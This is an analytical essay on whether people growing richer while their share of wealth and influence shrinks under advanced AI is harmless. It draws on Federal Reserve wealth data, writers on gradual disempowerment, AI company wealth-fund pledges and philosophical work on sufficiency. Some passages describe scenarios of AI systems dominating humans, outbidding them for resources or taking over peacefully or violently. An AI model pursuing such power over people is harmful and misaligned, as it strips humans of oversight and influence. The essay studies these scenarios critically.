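# Growing Richer While Losing Influence: Is a Shrinking Share Harmless under Advanced AI?

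## What it means to grow richer while losing influence

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make most people richer and safer than they are today while leaving them with a smaller share of the world's wealth and less say in collective decisions. Most households live on earnings from work. If AI systems come to do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, that income will go mainly to the systems' owners. Output may still grow so much that everyone else has more money than before, from savings, public benefits and whatever jobs remain.

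Some argue that people who have enough, or who have more than before, lose nothing that matters when others pull further ahead. Critics reply that a shrinking share reduces people's bargaining power and political influence, and may eventually lead them to lose the wealth itself. Much of the disagreement depends on what is shrinking and for whom.

### Amounts and shares

A group makes an absolute gain when it has more income, health or safety than before, whatever others have. It is in relative decline when its share of some total falls. Both happen at once when the group's own amount grows but the total grows faster.

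An invented society will serve as the running case. Its total income rises from 100 to 10,000. The income of the people who own no AI, the non-owners, rises from 60 to 600. Prices and population stay constant, so a non-owner can buy ten times as much as before. The new share follows from the two growth factors:

new share = old share × (own growth ÷ total growth) = 60% × (10 ÷ 100) = 6%

The owners' income meanwhile rises 235-fold, from 40 to 9,400. Non-owners start with one and a half times the owners' income and end with about a sixteenth of it. Over thirty years, income grows about 8% a year for non-owners and 20% a year for owners, so a non-owner who looked only at her own bank balance would think she had done extremely well.

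The starting figure of 60 roughly matches labour's share of the US economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that workers' pay has made up around 60% of US national output for over a century. The match is only rough because many workers also own shares in companies, and AI could make those shares more valuable.

Just as non-owners may lose share to owners, weak countries may lose share to strong ones, and humans as a whole may lose share to AI systems. Each gap can widen without the others. A country that builds advanced AI could raise its share of world income while most of its residents lose share at home. In the running case, if the 9,400 goes to human owners, humanity still receives all the income. If much of it goes to AI systems that hold their own property, a possibility Kulveit and colleagues raise, then human owners' share falls too. Anyone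 who says that "people" are losing ground therefore has to specify which group they mean and what total its share is measured against.

### Shares of wealth in the United States

The running case concerns income, which is what a household receives over a year. The best current measurements of shares, however, are of wealth, or net worth, which is what a household owns minus what it owes. The Federal Reserve publishes quarterly estimates for the United States going back to 1989. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that staff divide national totals for each kind of asset and debt among groups of households, using a detailed survey. Because the survey takes place only every three years, they interpolate between surveys and forecast the quarters after the latest one.

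The top 1% of U.S. households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31.1% a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that this is the highest share since the series began and that the bottom half of households held 2.3%. The bottom half held 2.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the January 2026 release of the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*. Part of the drop may come from revisions to the estimates, since the two figures were released eight months apart.

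The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* records a rise from $4.00 trillion to $4.28 trillion over the year to the second quarter of 2026, about 7% before inflation. On these figures, the bottom half of American households gained wealth in nominal terms while their share slipped.

These figures do not show a long, steady decline, and it would be a mistake to read them as the early years of the running case. According to Beren, the bottom half's share was 3.5% in 1989, rose to 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash, so today's 2.3% is a partial recovery. The households in each group also change from one quarter to the next, a limitation of the data that the economist Eric Zwick points out in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Zwick attributes much of the recent boom in share prices to technology companies but doubts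 that the widening gap within the top 1% reflects a deep structural change.

The accounts are more informative about who would gain if AI raised the value of companies. The bottom half held 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. Beren puts the top 1%'s share at about 51%. The accounts cannot show who owns AI companies in particular because, as Zwick told Osmonbekov, the method assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks.

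### Wealth, influence and two kinds of power

Influence here means the ability to affect collective decisions and the use of shared or contested resources. Money is one source of it. Krugman (2025) quotes Woodrow Wilson, who warned in his 1912 presidential campaign that men "big enough to own the government of the United States" were going to own it. People of ordinary means also exert influence through money, on a smaller scale, when they boycott a company or give to a cause.

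Work is another source of influence, and it does not depend on being rich. A strike hurts an employer who has no one else to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that workers and unions lose this leverage once AI can replace them, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens have representation. In the running case, a non-owner whose 600 arrives as a public benefit can spend ten times what she once earned, but she has lost this source of influence because she can no longer withhold anything the economy needs.

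Philosophers also distinguish power over people from power to do things. One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, especially those that are part of a flourishing life. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, applies this distinction to the possibility that AI systems seize control from humans, but it also fits the other pairs.

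The distinction between power to act and power over others matters because one person can gain power to act without taking anything from anyone. In Bales's example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more, and so can the patients who recover. But if one party has illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other party is thereby disempowered. Legitimate power over others need not have this effect. For example, a basketball coach who directs a consenting team for the players' own good does not disempower them. Bales therefore rejects the quick argument that because AI systems will become powerful, humans must lose power, since AI systems might acquire power to do things without acquiring power over people.

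There are less direct routes to the same result. Bales allows that an agent gathering resources may deprive others where easily acquired stocks are limited, and that it may later use its greater capacities to control people. He distinguishes three ways for humans to lose power:

- domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans;
- incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a good day-to-day life;
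- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Applied to the non-owners, the figures in the running case are evidence against incapacitation, at least as far as money can prevent it. They leave the other two open, because people with a tenfold income could have full political equality or live in a society where the owners decide everything important.

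### Relative disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues define relative disempowerment as a condition in which humans keep significant wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms but progressively lose relative economic influence. They contrast it with absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an outwardly wealthy economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

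In this scenario, labour's share of output first falls towards zero. People may still receive income from capital they own or from the state, possibly as a universal basic income, but AI systems control a growing share of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions. Because markets respond to spending, almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure, with little connection to anything humans want.

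They think prosperity could hide this, because the usual measures of economic success would all look good. The arithmetic of the running case supports them. Average income rises a hundredfold while non-owners' income rises only tenfold, and the average doesn't show that their share has collapsed. Statistics on shares would show the collapse, but they might still miss a shift from humans to AI systems. The Federal Reserve's accounts, for example, divide household wealth among households, so the shares add up to 100% however much property is held outside households.

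The rest of Kulveit and colleagues' account is a forecast of what markets would do if AI systems came to control most resources, and the present economy offers no direct test of it. A loss of influence could also be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count human disempowerment as permanent only when humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of getting it back. They accept that this could happen amid material prosperity, but they do not think that handing decisions to AI systems is enough to make disempowerment permanent as long as people can still revise the arrangement.

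### Harm, wrong and worse outcomes

A relative decline can be "bad" in three senses, and debates about AI often confuse them. It may harm the group's members by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. It may wrong them by denying them something they have a claim to. Or it may lead to a worse outcome, a world with less of value in it, whether or not any particular person has grounds for complaint.

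Harming someone is different from wronging them. A baker who opens a better shop across the street harms the existing baker but wrongs no one. A government that doubles a town's income and removes its residents from the electoral roll wrongs them, though it may leave them better off on balance. Similarly, Bales argues that one party dominates another when it exercises power over them for its own ends, even if the other happens to benefit. He counts this domination as a harm to weigh against the benefits. He also mentions a rival view, on which no domination occurs if the weaker party benefits overall. Someone who holds that view will object to far less in the running case.

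Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the outcome. They write that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if it never pushed the quality of life below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. They explicitly leave aside whether existing social systems are just, so their paper offers little help on whether anyone is wronged. Some losses of influence may also be welcome. Bales observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control.

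### The claim in premises

The claim that a shrinking share is harmless can now be set out as an argument:

1. Everyone has enough, and everyone is gaining.
2. Only absolute position matters: how much a person has, whatever share of the total it makes up.
3. The gains are secure.
4. Therefore the relative decline is harmless.

"Harmless" in the conclusion usually means that the decline neither harms nor wrongs anyone, so Premise 2 has to cover both. If absolute position determined only how well people's lives go, they might still have a claim of justice to an equal say. If any premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows, although the decline might still be harmless for some other reason. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is among those who defend relative decline in the case of AI.

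Premise 1 can be tested in two ways. The threshold test is to decide how much is enough, a question that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency made central, and whether 600 reaches that level. The baseline test is to decide whether to measure the non-owners' gains against their own past, a world without AI, or the division they could fairly have expected. The winners and losers of globalization provide a real case for checking both.

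Premise 2 may fail if some important goods are positional, meaning that their value to one person depends on how much others have. Influence may be positional, and so may safety, if a weaker party's protection depends on its strength relative to a rival's. The premise also fails if people have a claim to help decide the long-run future that no amount of personal comfort can satisfy.

Premise 3 depends on how the strong treat the property of the weak. A non-owner with an income of 600 and no influence keeps that income only as long as those with the other 9,400 cannot take it or choose not to. The evidence comes from groups that lost power while they still had wealth, and from small states that have stayed rich beside far stronger neighbours.

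## The case that a shrinking share is harmless

For decades people have defended unequal growth with the phrase "a rising tide lifts all boats". Americans usually credit it to President John F. Kennedy, though his speechwriter Ted Sorensen recalled taking it from the New England Council, a regional business group. Kennedy used it more narrowly than people do now, to argue for federal spending on poorer regions because regions that trade with one another prosper or decline together. History News Network's *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats* finds the phrase in speeches he gave in Wyoming in 1960, Colorado in 1962 and Arkansas in 1963, all about regional development and public works. At the opening of an Arkansas dam, he pointed out that the state's million cars came from Detroit, so a richer Arkansas made for a richer Michigan.

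Supporters of lower taxes on high incomes later took up the phrase. The economist Arthur Laffer, whose ideas influenced Ronald Reagan, wrote that his dream was "to make the poor richer, not to make the rich poorer". He also quoted Kennedy as saying that every American gains whenever any one American does. History News Network found no record of Kennedy saying this, and Laffer could not supply one.

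Laffer's version is close to the modern rising-tide argument, which holds that if a change leaves everyone better off, no one has a complaint, however unequal the gains. In the running case, the non-owners would have no complaint because they rise from 60 to 600, and the owners' 9,400 would be irrelevant. The argument combines a moral claim, that shares do not matter (Premise 2), with a factual one, that the gains will reach everyone and last (Premises 1 and 3). Kennedy had a reason to believe the factual claim, because the regions he was discussing needed one another's workers and customers. AI weakens that reason, so anyone who applies the argument to AI has to explain why the gains would still reach people whose work nobody needs.

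### Living well on 1% of world income

Matthew Barnett argues that humans could prosper with a shrinking share because they would still own property and the law would still protect them. In 2024 he criticised a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could describe two different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but are treated well and enjoy a high standard of living. In the other, AI systems keep humans poor and oppressed forever. Barnett considered the first acceptable and more or less the default outcome, and the second much worse and less likely. Dung replied that he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, and conceded that he could have defined the term more clearly.

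Barnett's prosperous future requires a lot of growth. Humans now receive virtually all of the world's income. If their share fell to 1%, the world economy would have to grow 100-fold to keep their total income the same. The running case has that much growth, so a 1% share would leave humanity with the same 100 it started with. Growth would have to be well beyond 100-fold for people to be much richer on less than 1%.

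Elsewhere Barnett distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humanity loses much of its share of wealth, prestige and decision-making authority, but AI systems do not attack people, steal their wealth or strip them of all their rights. He does not count it as peaceful if AI systems kill everyone as a side effect, for instance by overheating the atmosphere. He argues that a peaceful decline need not leave individuals worse off, and compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, many of whose members stayed rich after industrialisation. He adds that AI systems may deserve freedom and a part in shaping the future.

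This definition makes the moral question easier by assuming most of Premise 3. If AI systems took everything humans owned, Barnett would classify the result as violent, so his approval of peaceful disempowerment cannot show that the gains would last. He needs a separate argument that a peaceful future is likely, and the one he offers is that AI systems able to pursue their goals legally have less reason to rebel.

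### What humans would have to trade

One reader asked Barnett what humans could offer in trade to AI systems that outperform them at almost everything. He answered that people can own more than their labour. Under the rule of law, they could hold land, businesses and financial investments, and exchange these for goods and services. He compared them to retirees, who can live comfortably on savings, investments and government benefits without earning wages.

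Barnett also faced the objection that his argument assumes humans would earn as high a return on their capital as AI systems do. If AI systems invested better, they might end up owning everything. But a group that earns a lower return can lose share without becoming poorer. If growth in the running case continued at the same rates for another thirty years, non-owners' income would rise from 600 to 6,000 while their share fell from 6% to about 0.3%. They would still be better off as long as they did not spend down their capital and prices stayed stable. Stable prices may be the weaker assumption, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid humans for land and energy.

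The comparison with retirees also works better for people with assets. The bottom half of American households own very little stock, so many of them would depend on government benefits. Retirees receive such benefits partly because they vote and because younger workers expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have no such expectation, and critics dispute whether human votes would still count for much. So for people without property, the comparison assumes that humans keep their political influence.

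Barnett also thinks that laws could protect humans even if AI systems collectively became much more powerful and humans were too weak to defend what they own. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined. If everyone else decided to kill you or take your possessions, you could not stop them. Most people do not live in fear of this because society maintains laws that protect them.

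A critic replied that chimpanzees and dolphins could not have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats. People in a society are about equally vulnerable, so each has a reason to support laws against theft and murder, but humans get no comparable protection from respecting the territory of chimpanzees. Barnett's comparison of AI systems to the rest of society therefore holds only if AI systems would rely on the same laws that protect humans. He gives some reason to think they might, since AI systems need not act as a single group. He notes that people who together control more than 99% of the world's wealth could in principle seize the rest, but have never united to do it.

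Barnett relies on both claims. He thinks a tiny share is acceptable if people live well, and he expects institutions to keep them living well.

### Alexander and the "permanent underclass"

The essayist Scott Alexander puts more weight on the size of the gains. His *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) addressed well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" if they failed to get rich before AI replaced human labour. He thinks AI will probably lead either to annihilation or to abundance for all, with only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" in between. Even in that case, he tells his readers, they will be fine, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. At worst, he says, they will own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He urges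 them to spend the next few years on something that future generations will admire rather than on getting a slightly bigger moon.

The moon was a joke, but Alexander later spelled out the arithmetic behind it in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings can stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistribute enough:

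share of wealth needed = 1 ÷ growth factor

That comes to 1% after hundredfold growth and 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Alexander says that about 2% of American income now goes to others through charity and 25% through government, so he expects redistribution to reach the required level. The non-owners in the running example would need 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6%, to be as well off as before, and they receive ten times that.

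The calculation for savers assumes that today's shares would keep pace with the whole economy, even if new companies captured much of the growth. The comparison with present-day redistribution has a larger problem, because governments now redistribute a quarter of income in a country where the recipients can vote and most adults can work. That figure is poor evidence of what owners would give to people who had lost both kinds of leverage. Alexander also acknowledges that workers in the first industries to be affected "may have a very bad time" before growth arrives. He thinks this group could be very large and the bad period could outlast their savings.

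Alexander's moral claim is narrower than his essay's title might suggest. He thinks that turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one before the transition would bring little more than pride. But he calls gradual disempowerment, coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy "serious concerns" and wants people to fight them. He thinks these dangers have more to do with democracy, freedom, inequality and the meaning of life than with personal poverty. His essay therefore supports the claim that people could be comfortable with a small share of wealth, but not that they could lose influence without losing anything important.

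Alexander's hopes for equality depend partly on ordinary people keeping influence. His earlier essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) gives several reasons why extreme inequality might not last. One that he considers "pretty likely" is that governments stay in control of powerful AI and voters tax the fortunes of immortal, unemployed plutocrats until wealth evens out. Voters can do this only if elections still decide policy, and Alexander accordingly suggests keeping government democratic as one way to prevent permanent inequality.

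### What Laine concedes about comfort

That earlier essay was a reply to Rudolf Laine, who had argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, would make existing inequalities permanent. Laine accepts much of the optimistic case about living standards. He does not see material hardship as the main risk if AI is strong enough, because governments could pay everyone a basic income from the wealth AI creates.

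Laine even considers a case in which only the United States grows rich and its government gives nothing to foreigners. He estimates that American billionaires' fortunes would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, before 1% of their wealth could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. If their wealth doubled every six months, this would take eight years. He adds that people could still end up poor if growth were much slower or if much of the world's population lost power during the transition.

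Laine's main objection is that people would be comfortable but have no means of changing their position or the world. Most people's leverage comes from their labour, and money cannot easily replace talented people today. He cites Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet fell far behind. Once AI systems can do the work of the best engineers, people can run as many copies as they can afford. Outsiders would then have little chance of beating the rich, and states would have less reason to invest in their citizens.

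In a passage that Alexander quotes, Laine describes the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but people without much capital cannot affect the wider world. Laine also expects large differences between countries, since governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners. He notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

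Laine therefore grants Premise 1 if growth is fast enough, but he rejects Premise 2 and doubts Premise 3. He and Alexander both expect enormous growth to make material comfort affordable, and both would regret a world run by a few owners. They disagree mainly about how likely that world is and how long it would last.

### What AI companies promise

The leaders of AI companies mostly promise absolute gains. At the White House in September 2026, Elon Musk said that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance, with a "universal high income" and better healthcare for all, according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also said jobs would evolve rather than disappear. If he is right about jobs, people will keep some of the leverage that comes from work. A high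 income and good healthcare alone would not give anyone a say in how society uses AI.

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post about the company's plans. Zhao (2026), in *After OpenAI Announces Its IPO, Altman Sets Out "Three Goals"*, reports that they want everyone to receive a meaningful share of the prosperity AI creates. They also want power spread among many individuals, businesses, communities and countries, because they think concentrated power makes societies fragile. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) likewise describes Altman as opposing control by a handful of companies or governments. This position conflicts with Premise 2 because it treats the distribution of power as important even when everyone is prospering. But Zhao points out that the post gives no specific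 mechanism for balancing these principles against OpenAI's commercial interests.

The companies' more concrete proposals concern money. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government between 1% and 5% of its equity to start a Public Wealth Fund that would share returns with citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, 2026). In October 2026 Anthropic announced its own fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make direct payments to particular groups, and Anthropic mentions workers harmed by AI as one possible concern. Pollard and Grantham-Philips's *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (2026) reports that both companies describe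 sharing their wealth as imperative because AI could disrupt people's livelihoods.

These sums are small beside the incomes they might one day have to replace. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, the investor Peter Diamandis (2026) estimates that Anthropic's fund and Musk's SpaceX gift to American children together equal about two days of US pay. He also cites reports valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 5% stake is worth $75 billion to $100 billion, or a one-time payment of roughly $220 to $290 for each US resident. Alexander's calculation requires redistribution to reach 1% of all wealth after hundredfold growth. A 5% stake in AI companies would meet that target only if those companies made up at least a fifth of all wealth.

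Receiving income from a fund does not necessarily give people control over it. Anthropic will wholly own its fund, and its board will decide whether to add more shares. The company rules out using the fund's Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving, but this does not give recipients a vote. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported in late October that the fund's beneficiaries and governance were still undecided. A government-owned fund could give citizens some control through the officials they elect, but a stake of 5% or less would rarely decide a shareholder vote.

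## Deciding how much is enough

Whether the non-owners have enough depends on what they need enough of and how much counts as enough. An income of 600 might pay for food and housing many times over and still leave people unable to protect themselves politically. Most of the philosophical debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1987 article "Equality as a Moral Ideal", which defends the doctrine of sufficiency. This doctrine holds that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that having the same amount is unimportant in itself.

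### Frankfurt's argument

Frankfurt argued against economic egalitarianism, the view that it is desirable for everyone to have the same income and wealth. His first complaint was that this view distracts people into comparing their incomes with their neighbours' instead of working out what they themselves care about and how much money that requires. Chung (2016) recounts in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?* that Frankfurt called this effect "alienating".

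Frankfurt then argued that equality has no value of its own. People often defend it by arguing that gaps in money produce gaps in status or political influence. Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, quotes Frankfurt accepting that these may be convincing reasons to favour equality, but only as a means to something else. Frankfurt also rejected the argument that, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, equal shares produce the most satisfaction. People differ in how much satisfaction they get from money, and someone saving for an expensive purchase may value the last dollar they need far more than the ones before it.

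Sometimes equality would even be disastrous. In one of Frankfurt's examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and there are forty units. Equal shares give everyone four units, so everyone dies, while unequal shares could save eight. He concluded that poverty troubles us because poor people have too little, which would be just as bad if nobody else had more. He thought that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some people had more than others.

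Frankfurt set his threshold well above survival. A person has enough money when she is content with what she has, or could reasonably be, and has no active interest in getting more. Chung points out that this standard fits badly with the example of the forty units. Suppose contentment takes between six and twelve units, depending on the person. Forty units might then make at most six people content, and the other four would die. The example supports giving people enough to live on rather than the higher standard Frankfurt defended.

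### The thesis that the harmlessness claim needs

In her 2007 article "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough", the philosopher Paula Casal divided the sufficiency view into two theses. The positive thesis is that getting people up to the threshold is especially important, and the negative thesis is that inequalities among people who all have enough do not matter morally. Casal concluded that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them (summarised in Farrelly, *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, 2007).

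Hardly anyone rejects the positive thesis. Rondel observes that egalitarians almost unanimously think it is bad for people to have too little. But the positive thesis does not support the claim that a shrinking share is harmless. It gives a reason to help the non-owners if 600 is too little, but it doesn't settle whether they have a complaint about the owners' 9,400 if 600 is plenty. A defender of the claim needs the negative thesis to rule out that complaint.

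Even the negative thesis may not answer a complaint about power. Frankfurt held that no form of equality is valuable in itself, including equal rights and equal respect. But he acknowledged that richer people have more political influence, and in his 2015 book *On Inequality* he said that his arguments had no political implications and that he did not oppose policies to reduce inequality. A reader can agree with him about the value of equality and still think the non-owners are in danger.

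### Levelling down

Many people find sufficiency attractive because valuing equality seems to mean endorsing waste. Benbaji's *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005) gives the standard example of a world with both blind and sighted people. Blinding the sighted would make everyone equal. An egalitarian can say that this would be terribly wrong overall, but if equality is valuable in itself, the result would still be better in one respect. The levelling-down objection is that even this is absurd. In the running case, destroying 8,800 of the owners' income would leave each group with a total of 600 without helping any non-owner.

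The objection counts against valuing equality for its own sake, but it does not establish the negative thesis. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view also avoids the objection, because blinding someone benefits nobody, but it still favours sharing. Benbaji compares a world where everyone is at 50, one where half are at 50 and half at 100, and one where everyone is at 75. The priority view ranks the world where everyone is at 75 highest and the world where everyone is at 50 lowest. It therefore gives a reason to transfer income from the owners to the non-owners even if both groups have plenty.

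### Inequality among people who have plenty

Benbaji defends the negative thesis directly by asking whether benefiting Warren Buffett would matter more than benefiting Bill Gates if Buffett were much less well off. He thinks it would not matter even slightly more, since both men are doing extremely well. A supporter of the priority view can reply that Buffett has a claim too small for us to notice. Benbaji answers that we do not weigh the two men's claims at all, although he admits that the example is "by no means conclusive".

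He explains the example by saying that extra benefits to such people are luxuries, which also limits how far the example applies. Benbaji considers two people who have led long, happy lives and need a life-saving treatment, and he does not count a few more years as a luxury for either. People who need the treatment are badly off now, however good their lives have been. The non-owners' second car may be a luxury, but a say over who controls the police probably is not.

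Casal's main objection is that even if everyone had enough, it would seem deeply unfair for some people to inherit wealth, contacts and opportunities while others "inherit little more than a name". The philosopher Larry Temkin adds the case of two well-off job applicants, one of whom loses out because of race or religion. Robert Huseby, who defends sufficiency, replies that we can condemn discrimination as disrespectful without caring about equality. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, finds this reply incomplete. He imagines someone with 999 units of advantage who would have had 1,000, like her neighbour, if a person now dead had not discriminated against her. Nobody is left to blame or restrain, but Knight thinks that if we had one unit to give, we should give it to her.

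A more practical objection concerns taxes. Liam Shields, another defender of sufficiency, rejects the negative thesis partly because it gives no reason to condemn policies that take more from the worse off than from the better off, as long as everyone stays above the threshold. Suppose the threshold in the running case is 300, and a government takes nothing from the owners and 200 from the non-owners, leaving the non-owners with 400. Under the negative thesis, the non-owners have no complaint of distributive justice about the unequal burden. Most people would think they did, especially if the owners had written the tax law.

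### Where to put the line

Any threshold can look arbitrary. Richard Arneson, a critic of sufficiency, argues that people's opportunities to flourish lie on a smooth scale and that no point stands out as "enough". Roger Crisp, who supports sufficiency, suggested that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone. Casal replied that if eighty is plausibly more than enough, then seventy-something should be enough, and that Crisp would then have to let everyone die at that age if this gave a nontrivial benefit to somebody just below the threshold.

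Frankfurt's test of contentment has a different problem, since people can want too much or too little. Rondel mentions a tycoon who never stops wanting more, and Robert Goodin's example of a sharecropper who is satisfied with debt and low pay because he does not know that wages are higher elsewhere. Frankfurt could call the sharecropper's contentment unreasonable, but then he needs a standard of reasonableness that does not depend on how people feel.

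Frankfurt conceded that it is hard to specify how much is enough, but he thought this was a poor reason to prefer a mistaken theory. His reply is somewhat convincing in the running example, because a judge who can't decide whether enough is 80 or 200 can still see that 600 exceeds both. The arbitrariness of the threshold matters more when incomes are close to the disputed range, or when nobody can say what units to measure it in, as with influence.

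### How much weight the line should have

Even a precise threshold could be given too much weight. Most sufficientarians today give absolute priority to getting people to the threshold, or as near to it as possible, and Knight argues that this is excessive. In his example, the threshold is 100 units, and we can have either one person at 200 and another at 99, or both at 100. Absolute priority requires the second option, which leaves one person with 100 fewer units so that the other can have one more. It would still require this if billions of people each had to lose 100 units.

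Another of Knight's cases is closer to the politics of AI. In it, absolute priority favours levels of 300, 100 and 100 for three people over 200, 200 and 99. A government that followed this rule would have to choose a deal that gave AI owners most of the gains and lifted the last poor household over the line, rather than a far more even deal that left that household one unit short.

Unlike Casal's objection, Knight's also applies to sufficientarians who have given up the negative thesis. They can reply by treating the threshold as important but not overriding, so that large losses above it can outweigh tiny gains below it. This reply works only if the weights are sensible. Knight shows that if a unit below the threshold counts 101 times as much as a unit above it, a distribution of 100 and 100 still beats one of 200 and 99, by 20,200 to 20,199.

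Shields keeps a threshold in a way that avoids several of these problems. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), he argued that once people have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change in kind. He later called this the shift thesis. The priority view holds that the importance of helping someone declines smoothly as she gets better off, while Shields puts a break in that decline at the threshold, after which some reason to help may remain. Timmer (2021) notes that writers usually define sufficientarianism by combining two of three theses: positive, negative and shift. Whether a sufficientarian can call the non-owners' relative decline harmless therefore depends on which two they accept.

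Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, describes Shields as agnostic about inequality above the line, whereas Frankfurt was indifferent to it, meaning he did not think it unjust. An agnostic has not decided whether it is unjust, and so cannot assure the non-owners that they have no complaint. Vandamme also warns that people who profit from inequality may find it convenient to believe that sufficiency is enough for everyone else. The belief may still be true, but there is reason for caution when the people expressing it expect to own a large part of the AI economy.

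### The running case under three thresholds

One meaning of "enough" is that basic needs are met. After a tenfold rise in income, the non-owners as a group easily meet that standard unless they were desperately poor before. But the sufficiency view concerns individuals, and 600 is a group total. If a fifth of the non-owners received 560 of it, the other four-fifths would share 40, less than the 48 they would have shared if the original 60 had been split equally. We therefore need to know how income is spread among the non-owners before concluding that everyone has enough, or even that everyone is gaining.

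Contentment is harder to assess. Chung's example allows one person to need twice as much as another, so a tenfold rise might satisfy most non-owners but not all. Huseby adds that people may find it harder to be content when many others are much better off. Under Frankfurt's test, a person has enough money if she cannot reasonably blame her unhappiness on having too little of it. This gives an odd result for a non-owner who is miserable because the owners make every important decision. If another 100 would not give her a say, she may well have enough money by this test, even though her complaint is serious.

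A third possibility is that people have enough when they have enough influence to protect their interests. The income figures in the running case don't show whether the non-owners have that influence, since the figures fit both political equality and rule by the owners. If elections decide policy, the non-owners can vote out a government that threatens their benefits. If the owners choose the government and pay the benefits out of generosity, the non-owners receive the same 600 but can do little to keep it.

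A common error is to infer that the non-owners' loss of influence does not matter from the fact that they have enough income for a good life. The inference would work only if a high income guaranteed enough influence, or if influence mattered only because it helps to secure income. Even in the second case, one would still have to check whether the income was secure without that influence.

### Whether there can be enough influence

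A sufficientarian can avoid the error by setting a separate threshold for influence. The philosopher David Estlund provides the most useful starting point because he thinks political influence can be acceptably unequal. *Political Quality* (2000) distinguishes a person's input from her influence. Her input is the absolute amount of her political participation, which Estlund measures, for simplicity, by the money she spends on politics. Her influence is her fraction of everyone's input. This is narrower than the sense of "influence" adopted earlier, so "share of input" is a clearer name.

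Estlund argues that insisting on equal shares could leave too little political discussion. An audience probably learns more from a debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty than from one in which each speaks for two. He assumes that decisions improve when there is more input at the same level of equality, and when the same amount of input is spread more equally. He also assumes that extra input that widens the gap does more harm than good unless people with less also gain. He concludes that a departure from equality can improve decisions only if everyone gains input, and even then the inequality may be too great.

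His example is a city of 200,000 voters who each contribute $5 to election campaigns. The city starts selling vouchers worth $50 to a campaign. A voter's first voucher costs $50, and each additional one costs 75% more than the one before, so the fifth costs $468.95. If 5% of voters buy between one and five vouchers each, the surcharges raise enough to give each of the remaining voters a free $14 voucher. Everyone then contributes at least $19, the biggest spenders contribute $255, and the total rises from $1 million to about $5.1 million. An ordinary voter contributes nearly four times as much as before, but her share of the total falls by about a quarter.

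This seems to support the rising-tide argument, because the voters who lose share may still get better government. But the running case looks very different on Estlund's terms. Suppose both groups spend 1% of their income on politics and the owners are 5% of the population:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-owners' total input | 0.6 | 6 |
| Owners' total input | 0.4 | 94 |
| Non-owners' share of input | 60% | 6% |
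| Average owner's input compared with average non-owner's | about 13 times | about 300 times |

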